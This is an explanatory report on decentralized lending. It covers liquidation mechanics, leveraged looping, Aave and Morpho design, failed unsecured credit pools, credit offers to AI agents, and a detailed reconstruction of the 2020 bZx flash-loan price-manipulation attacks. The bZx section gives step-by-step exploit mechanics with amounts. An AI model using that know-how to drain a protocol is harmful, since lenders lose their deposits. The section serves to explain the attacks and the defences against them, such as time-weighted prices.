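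The lender is protected only if liquidators act quickly. In the example, liquidation becomes possible just below $7,500, and the collateral covers both the debt and the bonus down to $6,300. Liquidators must therefore act before ether loses another 16%. If they are too late, some of the debt may be left without collateral. During the period that Chiu and Danisman studied, Aave had a reserve for such bad debt. They put the reserve at about 10 cents per dollar of V3 deposits at the start of the period and about 2 cents in 2025. It consisted mainly of Aave's own governance token, which would probably lose value in a crisis that caused bad debt.

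### Why anyone borrows less than they pledge

One reason to lock up $10,000 of ether to borrow $6,000 is to get cash without selling the ether. The borrower keeps any future gain on it and may avoid the tax that a sale would trigger. Some people also borrow to collect reward tokens that a protocol distributes, or to lend the money elsewhere at a higher rate.

Other borrowers want to bet that a price will fall. A short seller deposits $10,000 in stablecoins, borrows $5,000 of ether and sells it. If ether drops 20%, buying it back costs $4,000, and the seller keeps $1,000 before interest. If ether rises, the debt grows while the collateral stays the same. If the position can be liquidated once the debt reaches 80% of the collateral, that happens after a 60% rise. Chiu and Danisman describe a trader who disclosed a $63 million short position in Curve's governance token on Aave in November 2022.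 The token's price rebounded, and the liquidation left Aave with $1.3 million of bad debt, which it covered from its reserves.

The third reason is leverage, and here the borrower uses the loan to buy more of the collateral.

### How looping multiplies exposure

A borrower starts with E dollars of ether and a loan-to-value limit of λ. The borrower deposits the ether, borrows λE in stablecoins, spends them on more ether and deposits that too. The new deposit supports a loan of λ²E, the next one a loan of λ³E, and so on. After n rounds the collateral is

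E(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ) = E(1 − λⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − λ).

With more rounds this approaches E/(1 − λ), and the debt approaches λE/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.8, $1,000 supports at most $5,000 of ether and $4,000 of debt:

| Rounds of borrowing | Ether held | Debt | Net capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,800 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $2,440 | $1,440 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $3,689 | $2,689 | $1,000 |
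| 10 | $4,571 | $3,571 | $1,000 |
| no limit | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Net capital stays at $1,000 in every row, while the effect of a price change grows. At the maximum, a 10% rise in ether adds $500 to the borrower's $1,000, and a 10% fall would subtract $500 if the position were not liquidated first.

It wouldn't survive. With a liquidation threshold of 0.85, the health factor starts at 5,000 × 0.85/4,000, or 1.06. It reaches 1 when the price has fallen by

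1 − λ/θ = 1 − 0.8/0.85 ≈ 5.9%,

where θ is the threshold. By then the ether is worth $4,706, and the borrower's stake is down to $706. If a liquidator repays half the debt at a 5% bonus, another $100 goes, leaving $606. A price fall of less than 6%, common in crypto, has cost the borrower 39% of the original stake.

The multiplier rises steeply with the limit. *Counted NFT Transfers* (2026) calculates a multiplier of 3.33 for loans against digital collectibles at a limit of 70%. At a limit of 90%, the multiplier is 10. A program can also skip the rounds by taking a flash loan of nearly $4,000, buying the ether, depositing everything, borrowing against it and repaying the flash loan, all in one transaction.

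High leverage makes more sense when the prices of the collateral and the debt move together. Holders of ether can stake it, locking it up to help secure the network in return for a yield, and receive a token that represents their claim on the staked ether. A looping borrower deposits that token, borrows plain ether, stakes it and repeats. At ten times leverage, the yearly return on the borrower's own money is 10y − 9r, where y is the staking yield and r is the borrowing rate. With a yield of 3% and a rate of 2.5%, the return is 7.5%. If the rate rises to 3.5%, the borrower loses 1.5% a year even if no prices move. Baude, Danos and El Khalloufi (2026), in *Leveraged positions on decentralized lending platforms*, add that a large borrower pushes up the rate by drawing down the pool. They derive the best way to split such a loan across several markets. Beyond some point, more borrowing reduces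 the profit, much as in arbitrage.

### How much leverage borrowers take

Most borrowers stay far from the maximum. Heimbach and Huang (2024), in *DeFi leverage*, used trade-by-trade data from major lending platforms on Ethereum to build a daily record of what each account owned and owed. Leverage, which they measured as assets divided by net capital, was typically between 1.4 and 1.9 overall, or 29 to 47 cents of debt per dollar of assets. Larger and more active borrowers had higher leverage. Heimbach and Huang suggest that fear of automatic liquidation keeps people below the limits. However, the data cover individual accounts, so a trader with several accounts, or with an offsetting bet on a centralised exchange, may carry more or less risk than the data show.

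Chiu and Danisman looked for looping directly. They counted a loan as looped if the user swapped the borrowed token for more of the collateral within a day and borrowed against that within another day. About $22 billion of the $103 billion borrowed over the period met this test, but only 8% of the borrowing transactions did. The test is approximate, but longer time windows gave similar results. (These totals add up every new loan. The amount outstanding at any one time peaked at around $12 billion.)

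All of this looping was done by 579 accounts, 2% of active users. Their median health factor was 1.44, against 1.84 for everyone else. If the debts were all in dollars, a price fall of 31% would have brought the median looping account to liquidation, compared with 46% for other accounts. Most loopers stopped well short of the theoretical maximum. They also used flash loans more than other accounts did. Chiu and Danisman attribute this to the difficulty of closing a looped position, since the borrower has no spare money to repay the debt and can't withdraw the collateral until it is repaid. With a flash loan, the borrower can pay off the debt first, then sell some of the freed ether to repay the flash loan.

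Some accounts are much closer to liquidation than the median account. In *Liquidations*, Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020) studied Compound, another lending protocol, from its launch to September 2020. They found that a 3% change in the price of one asset could expose more than $10 million to liquidation.

### Waves of liquidation

Liquidations come in bursts. In Chiu and Danisman's data, the ten largest waves account for about 80% of the value liquidated on V3 over more than two years. The biggest, in August 2024, reached $258 million across 2,169 liquidations, and 15 users accounted for half of it. In the day before a typical wave peaked, most of the accounts affected were small, and the large ones followed in the last two hours.

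Chiu and Danisman examined what lowered each user's health factor in the hour before that user's largest liquidation. Falling collateral prices explained 84% of the drop, rising prices of the borrowed asset 11%, and interest about 4%. Borrowing more or withdrawing collateral had little effect.

Chiu and Danisman put the cost to borrowers at 10% to 30% of the value liquidated. The bonus makes up 5 to 10 percentage points, and the rest is the gain borrowers missed when prices recovered, measured at the highest price in the following days. Nobody sells at exactly the top, so the upper end overstates what a real borrower lost. They also tested whether liquidations depress prices for longer than a few days and found no significant effect, but ten waves are a small sample for ruling one out.

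A harder test came on 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese imports. According to Chaos Labs (2025), which advised Aave on risk, bitcoin fell about 12% within 30 minutes, from $116,500 to $102,700, and ether fell about 20%. A 20% fall wipes out the entire stake of someone who has looped to five times leverage. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, said the protocol had liquidated $180 million of collateral in an hour without human intervention (The Defiant, 2025).

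This was not Aave's largest wave of liquidations. Blockworks, a crypto research and news firm, puts the waves of August 2024 and February 2025 at $272 million and $204 million. It was also a small part of the day's liquidations across all crypto markets, which Halm (2025), in *Flash Crash Liquidations and Market Resilience*, estimates at about $19 billion. Halm writes that Aave and Morpho avoided bad debt. Chaos Labs mentions deficits at Aave, but the income from liquidation bonuses outweighed them, leaving a net profit of $1.5 million. Both firms make their living from this business, but it still seems that liquidators kept up with one of the fastest price falls on record.

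The liquidators were well paid. In *Signals and Spoils*, Sevim and Torres (2026) collected all 2,986 Aave liquidations of that day on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism. They counted 113 liquidators on the last three networks. The ten most active on Arbitrum together earned about $2.5 million after transaction costs. One made $915,000 from 59 liquidations, more than half of it from a single liquidation, while its median profit per liquidation was $818. A liquidator on Base earned $1,271 from 22 liquidations. No liquidator they analysed lost money over the day, but some lost more than $2,500 on a single liquidation because of the cost of competing for it. The sample leaves out any program that competed all day and never won.

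Flash loans let a program with no money of its own liquidate loans, but a few specialists carry out many of the liquidations. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) covers 18,750 Aave liquidations on Ethereum from 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the top five liquidators carried out 46% of them. On Ethereum, some of the profit now goes back to the protocols. Sevim and Torres describe a system in which liquidators bid in a sealed auction for the right to act immediately after a price update. The proceeds go toward buying Aave's governance token and the token of Chainlink, which supplies the prices.

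### The size of the market

In July 2025 Aave held about $34 billion, which Chiu and Danisman put at half of all assets in DeFi lending, so the whole sector held nearly $70 billion. By October 2025 Aave held more than $42 billion, according to The Defiant. Depositors withdrew billions after the losses of April 2026. Morpho counted $25 billion in active loans the following month. If the protocols were still lending out 40% of deposits, as V3 did on Ethereum in 2024, deposits would have been roughly $60 billion. This is a reasonable but rough guide to the scale in late 2026, since both totals move with crypto prices.

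Deposits also overstate how much wealth people have brought in. The looping borrower with $1,000 appears in the statistics with $5,000 of collateral.

Next to banks the sector is tiny. Chiu and Danisman compare V3 on Ethereum with the five major US banks in 2024:

| | Aave V3 on Ethereum | Average of five US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | $6.0 billion | $886 billion |
| Loans as a share of deposits | 40% | 61% |
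| Net interest margin | 0.64% | 2.48% |
| Bad loans | 0% | 0.59% |

The margin is the lender's net interest income as a share of what it has lent or invested, and Aave's is low partly because it has no branches or loan officers to pay. The comparison in the last row favors Aave because the banks' figures include loans on which borrowers have stopped making payments, some of which the banks will recover, while Aave's figure includes only debt that remains after liquidators have taken all the collateral. The figures also predate the losses of 2026.

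### Who decides what counts as collateral

Someone has to choose which assets a protocol accepts. Anyone can create a token for the cost of gas and set its price by trading it with themselves. If lending contracts accepted every token, people would soon empty the pools by borrowing against worthless ones. Aave's token holders therefore vote on which assets to accept and on the borrowing limit and liquidation threshold for each, usually on the advice of paid risk managers. They also cap how much of an asset the protocol takes in or lends out. Caps matter most for thinly traded tokens, because liquidators can sell only a small fraction of what a trading pool holds before their discount on the collateral no longer covers their costs.

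Risk managers' judgments can decide who loses money. Long before the October 2025 crash, Aave's risk managers had set the protocol to value USDe, a stablecoin popular as collateral, at the price of USDT. When USDe's price dropped on the exchange Binance during the crash, borrowers who had pledged it on Aave kept their positions. Blockworks notes that the decision was controversial. If USDe's reserves had been impaired, Aave would have kept valuing it at USDT's price, and depositors could have borne the loss.

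Aave and Morpho now organise this screening differently. Aave's fourth version (V4), which launched on Ethereum on 30 March 2026, keeps deposits in shared pools called hubs. Borrowers use separate markets, called spokes, each with its own collateral rules and a limit on how much it can draw from the hub. This should limit the damage that a problem in one spoke does to the others. Aave can also charge borrowers a surcharge based on the quality of their collateral, much as a bank sets rates based on the borrower's credit record.

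V4 also changes liquidation. The bonus rises as a loan gets weaker, which draws liquidators to the most dangerous loans first, and the liquidator normally repays only enough to bring the health factor back to a target T. With collateral C, debt D, threshold θ and bonus b, the most a liquidator can repay is

(T·D − θC) / (T − θ(1 + b)).

Aave Labs, in *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine*, presents this as better for borrowers than V3's rule, which fixes the repayment at half the debt. For the earlier loan, with $7,400 of ether against $6,000 of debt and the bonus still at 5%, a target of 1.05 allows a repayment of $1,810, compared with $3,000 under V3. A target of 1.2 allows $3,556. In this example, V4 allows a smaller repayment than V3 only if token holders set the target below about 1.13.

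Morpho gives its token holders less to decide. Each market has one collateral asset and one loan asset, and its creator permanently sets the liquidation limit, choosing from a list that governance has approved. The limit L also determines the liquidator's bonus, since the liquidator receives collateral worth 1/(0.3L + 0.7) times the debt repaid. Morpho's *Liquidation* gives an example with a limit of 86%, a debt of $87,000 and collateral worth $100,000. A liquidator who repays the full debt receives $90,814 of collateral, a bonus of 4.4%. If the collateral doesn't cover the debt, only the lenders in that market bear the loss.

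| | Aave V4 | Morpho |
|---|---|---|
| Where the money comes from | a hub that several markets share | the lenders in one market |
| Collateral limits | adjustable, by token holders or a curator | fixed when the market opens |
| Interest rate | line with a kink | curve that also shifts over time |
| Debt a liquidator may repay | normally enough to reach the target | part or all |
| Liquidation bonus | rises as the loan weakens | set by the market's limit |

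Permanent limits protect borrowers from sudden rule changes, but nobody can tighten them when a market's collateral becomes riskier. Lenders have to notice the risk and withdraw their money. Many delegate this to curators, firms that manage pooled deposits and choose which markets to fund.

Aave has started to use curators too. On 22 October 2026 it opened three markets on Ethereum whose risk settings are managed by Sentora, the firm that published Halm's account of the 2025 crash. According to EconoTimes' *Aave Launches First Externally Curated V4 Markets With Sentora* (2026), Aave's token holders still own the contracts and can dismiss Sentora. The proposal behind the markets calls for a 48-hour delay before any change that increases risk, and gives objectors two weeks to challenge new collateral. But it assigned nobody to review Sentora's submissions and set aside no money for reviews.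 LlamaRisk, one of Aave's risk advisers, said it had not examined the settings. The proposal also offers Sentora half of the revenue, which gives the firm a reason to accept more collateral.

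## Unsecured loans and the return of the credit check

In an open lending market, any loan that lasts longer than one transaction requires collateral, no matter who sets the rules. Lenders insist on it because borrowers can create accounts for free and lose nothing by abandoning them.

### When defaulting pays

Suppose a borrower owes D and has pledged collateral worth C. Let V be what the borrower would lose by ruining the account's reputation. If no court can reach the borrower, defaulting pays whenever

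D > C + V.

For a new account without collateral, C is zero. V is also zero, even if the owner could borrow profitably through the account for years, because a replacement account would offer the same opportunity. The owner therefore gains by defaulting on a loan of any size. Partial collateral doesn't remove this incentive. A borrower who defaults on a $100 loan backed by $80 of collateral gains $20, and could collect $20,000, minus gas fees, by repeating this from a thousand accounts.

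*Monetary Stabilization in Cryptocurrencies* (2019) proves that only fully collateralized loans survive where nobody has a fixed identity. In the proof, a borrower spends each loan on more collateral and borrows again, until the extra demand has raised the collateral's price to the value of the loan. In practice, the lenders would probably run out of money first, which would also end unsecured lending.

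An established account, by contrast, can have a V above zero. If access to credit earns the account's owner $10 a month indefinitely, and the owner discounts future income by 2% a month, that access is worth $500 today, so the owner would rather repay any debt smaller than that. But this assumes that the record can't be replaced. If a new account can reach the same standing in six months, a default costs the owner only six months of income, worth about $56 today.

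Lenders can raise V by giving new accounts worse terms. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that cooperation can survive among people who change names at will if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first. In lending, that would mean tiny loans or high fees for every new account, including those of honest borrowers.

A good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because it attracts more money to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a service provider whose customers entrust it with an amount v. It can steal a share θ of this or earn a fee f per dollar by working honestly. If it forfeits a stake of s per dollar when it cheats and pays κ to start again, then cheating brings in more than honest work in the current period whenever

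(θ − f − s) · v > κ,

leaving aside the cost of doing good work and of tying up the stake. A borrower can keep the whole loan, so θ is 1. If the borrower earns 2% on the money and can start again for free, the stake has to reach 98% of the loan before defaulting loses its immediate appeal. With a smaller stake, only the prospect of future business can keep the borrower honest.

In *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments*, Chen and Golab (2026) look for conditions under which that prospect is enough. Buyers have credit limits above their collateral but settle every four hours, which keeps debts small. Everyone can verify who has paid, and a defaulter loses collateral and future credit. The prototype shows that such a system can run cheaply, but not that real buyers would repay.

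### Borrowing against someone else's deposit

A borrower without collateral can look for someone who has it and trusts them. Aave introduced this arrangement, called credit delegation, in July 2020. A depositor approves another account to borrow up to a set amount of a given token, and the debt goes on the depositor's position. According to Aave's *Credit Delegation*, the contract rejects any loan that would expose that position to liquidation.

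Suppose a depositor with $10,000 of ether in Aave lets a friend borrow $5,000 against it, and the friend disappears. The depositor can repay the $5,000 or leave the debt to grow until a liquidator takes some of the ether. Aave's pool has full collateral throughout, so the loan is unsecured only between the two friends.

The depositor therefore has to judge the borrower. Aave offered depositors a template for a legal agreement that they could enforce through arbitration or the courts. By August 2020, according to CoinDesk's *No Collateral Required*, there had been one deal, which Aave's own staff arranged for the exchange DeversiFi. DeversiFi described the arrangement as a way to use "real world relations" to get unsecured loans. A depositor can also delegate credit to a smart contract that can only follow a fixed strategy, so the borrower can't run off with the money, though the strategy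 can still lose it.

### Pools with human underwriters

Maple, Goldfinch and TrueFi lent depositors' money to companies without collateral. On such platforms, an underwriter, usually the pool's manager, examines a company's finances and approves the loan. In *The Return of Uncollateralised Lending in Crypto*, Colebrander reports that Maple's managers typically put $100,000 of their own money into the pools they ran, but argues that the fees for making loans outweighed this stake and rewarded volume over quality. If a borrower defaulted, the depositors bore nearly all the loss.

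In 2022 crypto prices collapsed and several borrowers failed:

| Borrower | Platform | Default | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babel Finance | Maple | June | $10 million, of which depositors lost $7.9 million |
| Blockwater | TrueFi | October | $3.4 million loan, with about $2.96 million still owed |
| Invictus Capital | TrueFi | October | $1 million |
| Orthogonal Trading | Maple | December | $36 million |

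The Babel and Orthogonal figures come from CoinDesk's *FTX Contagion Spreads as Orthogonal Trading Gets Default Notice for $36M Debt* (2022). The TrueFi figures come from The Block's *South Korean firm Blockwater defaults on $3 million loan from TrueFi* and CryptoSlate's *TrueFi issues notice of default to VC firm Blockwater on $3.4m loan*. Maple's bad debt reached $54 million in December 2022, nearly half of the $112 million its pools had on loan at the start of the month, according to FXStreet's *Maple finance's $54m of sour debt shows risks of crypto lending* (2022).

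Orthogonal's lenders already knew the firm, which ran its own lending pool on Maple. That pool had made $563 million of loans since May 2021. When the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Orthogonal repeatedly told its underwriter, M11 Credit, that it had only $2.5 million there, according to The Block's *Orthogonal Trading defaults on $36 million of loans on Maple Finance*. On 3 December it admitted to much larger losses. It owed $31 million to one M11 pool, about 80% of that pool's loans. A manager's stake of $100,000 would have covered 0.3% of that debt.

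The lenders at least had a company to pursue, which they would not have had if the borrower had been a program that nobody had registered as a company. In *Unsecured Lending Onchain is Hard*, the newsletter writer proofofpeg says they had to hire the firm Kroll as liquidators and go to court in the British Virgin Islands, and considers such a process impractical for a small protocol.

Goldfinch lent mostly to businesses in emerging markets. Investors called backers chose the borrowers and took the first losses, and a larger pool of passive deposits was automatically lent to the same borrowers. One borrower, Lend East, repaid only $4.25 million of a $10.2 million loan. Losses on that loan and on loans of about $7 million to Stratos and $5 million to Tugende came to nearly $18 million, more than the backers' share could absorb. By late 2025, proofofpeg counted all eight loans in the passive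 pool as distressed. Goldfinch has since turned to offering stakes in credit funds run by established managers.

Maple also changed course, and every pool it opened the following year required collateral worth more than the loan, according to DL News' *Why Maple is ditching under-collateralised lending*. In 2025 the three largest unsecured protocols had $134 million on loan, by Colebrander's count, compared with $19.8 billion at three of the biggest collateralized lenders. Wildcat accounted for $103 million of the unsecured total. Its staff approve the borrowers, mostly trading firms, and lenders choose which of them to fund. If a borrower defaults, the lenders organize any recovery themselves, as Wildcat's adviser Evgeny Gaevoy explained in crypto.news' *Is crypto lending making a comeback*. Gaevoy also runs Wintermute, one of Wildcat's borrowers.

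### Scores, bank records and income

Replacing the underwriter with a formula would make lending cheaper. Cred Protocol calculates credit scores from the public histories of more than 200 million addresses. *zLend* (2026) reconstructs an account's daily balances to estimate whether its owner can repay a short-term loan, and cites evidence that mobile phone records predict repayment about as well as credit bureau scores.

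Unsecured lending needs more than a prediction of repayment, though. Borrowers can still abandon a bad score, and once a good one unlocks loans, people have a reason to manufacture the history behind it. The lender also still bears the loss when a borrower defaults. The research firm Four Pillars blames the failure of on-chain credit on weak enforcement, identity and continuity. It notes that Spectral, once a prominent scoring company, moved to software for AI agents in 2024.

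3Jane, a newer lender, ties the account to a person's finances. The borrower connects a bank or exchange account, and software produces a cryptographic proof that the balance exceeds $10,000, for example, without revealing the exact figure. If the borrower defaults, 3Jane's design calls for licensed US debt collectors to bid for the right to recover the money. The collectors can damage the borrower's ordinary credit score or go to court, so somebody must be able to identify the borrower after a default.

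Credit Coop relies on income instead. Its contract receives the borrower's revenue, deducts the loan repayment and passes on the rest, so the lender depends less on the borrower's honesty than on revenue continuing to arrive at an address the borrower can't change. The card company Rain uses it because Rain owes Visa money every day but collects from cardholders at the end of the month. By August 2025, $175 million a month was moving through this arrangement without a default, according to proofofpeg. That figure is turnover, not the amount on loan at any one time. Visa was testing a similar idea in September 2026, with stablecoin loans to card programs, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Tests Stablecoin Loans to Fund Card Program Growth* (2026).

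### Can lenders do without information?

Aramonte and colleagues made the general argument in the month that Babel defaulted. A lender that knows nothing about its borrowers can't screen them, so it has to take collateral. This shuts out people without assets and makes credit expand when crypto prices rise and shrink when they fall. Borrowers also can't earn better terms by repaying reliably, because the collateral's value determines whether a loan continues. Their remedy was real names, credit scores and collateral from outside crypto, which they expected to make DeFi more centralized.

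In *The Edges of Finance* (2024), the crypto investment firm Paradigm objected to the comparison with banks in BIS research on DeFi lending. It argued that the comparison ignores what is distinctive about each kind of lending and exaggerates how much banks dominate credit assessment. This is a reasonable defence of collateralized lending, but it doesn't explain how to lend to a stranger without collateral.

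Others argue that public ledgers give lenders better information than banks have, because lenders can watch a borrower's position in real time. But a public ledger would not have shown Orthogonal's hidden losses, which were on a centralized exchange.

*Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, 2026) describes a mechanism that needs neither legal names nor collateral. The protocol assumes that a few "seed" accounts are creditworthy. Every other borrower needs a sponsor, who gives up part of their own credit limit. Suppose a seed with a $1,000 limit passes $400 to Ana, who passes $100 to Ben. The three can now borrow $600, $300 and $100. If Ben splits his credit among ten accounts, they still share $100. If he borrows it and defaults, the protocol cancels his credit and takes $100 off the seed's original $1,000, so total credit falls to $900.

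Borrowers can also earn higher limits by repaying, which gives them a reason to repay until the limit is high enough to be worth stealing. Estevez therefore caps each increase at the risk premium the borrower has just paid. If a tenth of loans default, the lender needs a premium of 0.1/0.9, or $11.11 on a $100 loan, to break even. A borrower who pays it gains at most $11.11 of extra credit, so they can't profit by stealing the extra credit later. The lenders may still lose money, because the same $11.11 is supposed to cover other people's defaults.

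In theory, the mechanism solves the problem of free accounts by moving the credit check to the seeds and sponsors. Estevez acknowledges that it cannot create trust from nothing, and the analysis does not cover groups of sponsors who conspire to default.

### Loans offered to AI agents

AI agents that handle money by themselves have begun to attract similar offers. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents without assets pledge their reputation, a score for past work that a default would damage. The threat of a lower score may deter some defaults, but when an agent does default, the lender can't sell its reputation to recover the loan.

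Such reputations are also cheap to fake. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard in use since January 2026, lets anyone register an agent and leave feedback on it. *AgentValve* (2026) found that over 98% of feedback records on three blockchains had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median record cost $0.055 in gas on Ethereum and $0.0042 on BNB's chain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) compared the scores of agents rated on both BNB's chain and Base. Nearly all of them scored 90 to 100 on BNB's chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and there was almost no correlation between an agent's scores on the two chains.

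The offers with a clear backer rely on a person or company instead:

| Offer | Whose credit supports it | Who bears the loss | Loan volume reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Credit | the agent's owner, through Aave's credit delegation | the owner | none |
| Bank of Bots | operators who extend credit to their own agents | the operator | none |
| Natural | Natural, a company that borrows from the investor Upper90 | Natural, then Upper90 if Natural fails | none, but a $100 million credit line |
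| Clawloan | the protocol's depositors | the depositors | zero loans by February 2026 |

Agent Credit launched on 9 February 2026 (Product Hunt, *Agent Credit*, 2026). ustack's *Agent Credit* presents it as a way for owners to avoid constantly topping up an agent's wallet. The owner risks as much as they would by giving the agent an allowance of the same size, but doesn't have to sell crypto to fund it. Bank of Bots also promises that its credit lines will keep agents working when their wallets are empty, according to FF News.

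The $100m reported in FinTech Global's *Natural lands $100m credit line for AI agent payments* is the most Natural can draw, not the amount agents have borrowed. Natural's chief executive spoke of growing from a "first million dollars of deployed credit", which suggests that lending had barely started.

Clawloan came closest to lending to software as the borrower. George (2026), an AI agent, describes in the blog post *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money* how it registered there and applied for a loan, but the application failed with a server error. The protocol held $71 and had four registered bots. According to Feedbagel's *ClawCredit Offers Autonomous Credit Lines for AI Agents*, ClawCredit advertises credit for computing power and other online services. It requires an invitation code and has no reported volume either.

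3Jane plans to lend to agents whose code binds them to the loan's terms, and expects this to allow much lower interest rates. Code can stop an agent from sending borrowed money to an unapproved address, but it can't prevent a trade from losing money or recover what the agent has already spent on computing time.

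## Price manipulation with borrowed money: the bZx attacks of 2020

A flash loan, which lasts for a single transaction, is safe for its lender, but other protocols can lose money while the borrower has it. In February 2020, a month after Aave's first flash loan, two attacks cost the depositors of bZx, a lending protocol on Ethereum, more than 5,000 ETH. The attackers needed little more than gas money to start and kept about 3,575 ETH, worth roughly $1 million at the time. Different people may have carried out the two attacks, according to *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks*, published by the smart contract auditing firm Quantstamp.

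bZx offered margin trading as well as ordinary collateralized loans. A margin trader puts up a stake, and the protocol adds a larger sum from its lenders and makes the trade. The stake can be smaller than the loan because the protocol keeps whatever the trade buys and can sell it if its value drops. The lenders are therefore safe only if the trade gets a fair price.

### 15 February: a trade at three times the market price

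Qin and colleagues reconstructed both attacks from blockchain records. On 15 February the attacker borrowed 10,000 ETH from dYdX and then took these steps in the same transaction:

1. The attacker deposited 5,500 ETH in Compound and borrowed 112 WBTC against it.
2. The attacker sent bZx 1,300 ETH as the stake for a leveraged bet that ether would fall against bitcoin.
3. bZx added 4,337.62 ETH of its lenders' money and spent the total, 5,637.62 ETH, on WBTC in a Uniswap pool.
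4. The attacker sold the 112 WBTC from Compound into the same pool for 6,871.41 ETH and repaid dYdX.

The pool was far too small for bZx's order. It held 2,817.77 ETH and 77.09 WBTC, which set the price at 36.55 ETH per WBTC, and bZx paid in twice as much ether as the pool held. Under the constant-product rule, an order of that size costs three times the starting price on average and raises the pool's price ninefold. bZx got only 51.35 WBTC, at an average of 109.79 ETH each. The attacker then sold WBTC into the inflated market at an average of 61.35 ETH, when it cost about 39 ETH elsewhere.

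The attacker's account for the whole operation looks like this:

| Step | Change in ETH |
|---|---|
| Flash loan from dYdX | +10,000.00 |
| Collateral locked in Compound | −5,500.00 |
| Stake sent to bZx and abandoned | −1,300.00 |
| Sale of 112 WBTC on Uniswap | +6,871.41 |
| Flash loan repaid | −10,000.00 |
| **Left when the transaction ended** | **71.41** |
| 112 WBTC bought back over two days | −4,377.72 |
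| Collateral returned by Compound | +5,500.00 |
| **Total gain** | **1,193.69** |

Most of the gain came after the flash loan had ended. The attacker still owed Compound 112 WBTC and bought them in small amounts over the next two days, at an average of 39.08 ETH each. If WBTC had risen above 49.1 ETH, about 26% above that average, buying it back would have cost more than the collateral was worth. The attacker therefore took some market risk, but it was small over two days.

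bZx's lenders had put in 4,337.62 ETH and were left with 51.35 WBTC, worth 2,007 ETH at the market price. They lost 2,331 ETH, about 1,137 ETH more than the attacker gained. That difference was still in the Uniswap pool. The attacker's sale had pushed the pool's quote down to 11.50 ETH per WBTC, and anyone could now buy cheap WBTC there. An arbitrage trader who paid in 1,234 ETH would have brought the pool back to its starting balances and received 60.65 WBTC, worth about 2,370 ETH. Compound and dYdX lost nothing.

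bZx's contracts contained a test that should have prevented this. It compared a margin trader's collateral with the debt, and at market prices the WBTC covered only 46% of the loan. Qin and colleagues found that the code did not invoke the test properly. The security firm PeckShield, whose analysis appears in The Bitcoin Street Journal's *bZx Hack Full Disclosure (With Detailed Profit Analysis)*, traced the fault to a condition that skipped the test for this kind of order.

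The bug alone would have been harmless, because a margin trade at a normal price leaves a solvent position even without a solvency check. Quantstamp's *Market Dynamics of the 1st bZx Hack* likewise points out that the attacker also had to move the market.

### 18 February: a stablecoin at two and a half times its value

Three days later an attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH from bZx itself, which charged nothing for flash loans, and used part of it to buy sUSD, a dollar stablecoin issued by the protocol Synthetix. bZx accepted sUSD as collateral and took its price from two markets, Uniswap and a reserve on the exchange Kyber. Both were thin, so spending 540 ETH in one and 360 ETH in the other moved the price from 268.30 sUSD per ETH to about 108. bZx then valued each sUSD at about two and a half times as much as before.

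The attacker bought another 943,838 sUSD from Synthetix, where the price had not moved, and pledged the whole amount to bZx for a loan:

| Step | Change in ETH |
|---|---|
| Flash loan from bZx | +7,500.00 |
| sUSD bought on Uniswap | −540.00 |
| sUSD bought on Kyber | −360.00 |
| sUSD bought from Synthetix | −3,517.86 |
| Loan from bZx against 1,099,841 sUSD | +6,799.27 |
| Flash loan repaid | −7,500.00 |
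| **Gain** | **2,381.41** |

bZx required collateral worth 1.5 times the loan. At the normal price the sUSD was worth 4,099 ETH and would have supported a loan of about 2,733 ETH. At the distorted price it appeared to be worth over 10,000 ETH, and bZx lent 6,799 ETH against it. The attacker then had no reason to repay. The lenders were left with 4,099 ETH of collateral and a loss of 2,700 ETH. The attacker's gain was smaller by 319 ETH, which is what it cost to overpay for sUSD in the two thin markets. Gas came to $119.

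In this attack, bZx did check the collateral, but at a false price. Comparing its two price sources would not have revealed the problem, because the attacker moved both and they ended within about 2% of each other.

The attacker's gain and bZx's loss are easy to confuse. The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020) puts the loss on 18 February at $645,000, which is close to what the attacker gained. Quantstamp measures the loss as the debt that the collateral didn't cover, and puts it at about $640,000 for the 15 February attack and $800,000 for the 18 February attack.

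### A warning five months earlier

bZx knew about the price problem. A security researcher who goes by samczsun, in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, had described how a trader could distort the prices that bZx read and take all its available funds within a single transaction. Kohli, in *Announcing DeFi Audits & The Holistic bZx Post-Mortem*, dates this post to 30 September 2019 and criticizes bZx's response, which was to add a check on the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices. That doesn't help much, because a trading pool that someone has pushed to a false price can still quote a narrow spread around it.

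The exchange service 1inch also alleged that it had told bZx about a different vulnerability, worth $2.5 million, more than a month before the attacks, and that bZx had neither informed its users nor paid a reward. According to The Block, bZx's co-founder Kyle Kistner apologized for the late payment. In March bZx announced that it had redesigned its price oracle and the way it reviewed new code.

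The Defiant reported at the time that some people blamed flash loans and others blamed bZx's code. Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, was among those who criticized the use of current market prices where an average over time would have been safer. bZx's founders replied that the price source had played no part in the attack of 15 February, which fits Qin and colleagues' reconstruction. But bZx acknowledged that price manipulation caused the second attack.

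### How the defences work

A time-weighted average price weights each price by how long it lasted. If someone multiplies the price by m for a time t, an average over a period T rises by a fraction

(m − 1) · t / T.

A price distortion that begins and ends inside one transaction has no effect on an average of end-of-block prices. If the attacker of 18 February had kept the price at 2.47 times its normal level for a full 12-second block, a 30-minute average would have risen by 1.47 × 12/1,800, or about 1%. The attacker would also have needed money from another source, since a flash loan can't stay open until the next block, and arbitrage traders would have been taking that money in the meantime.

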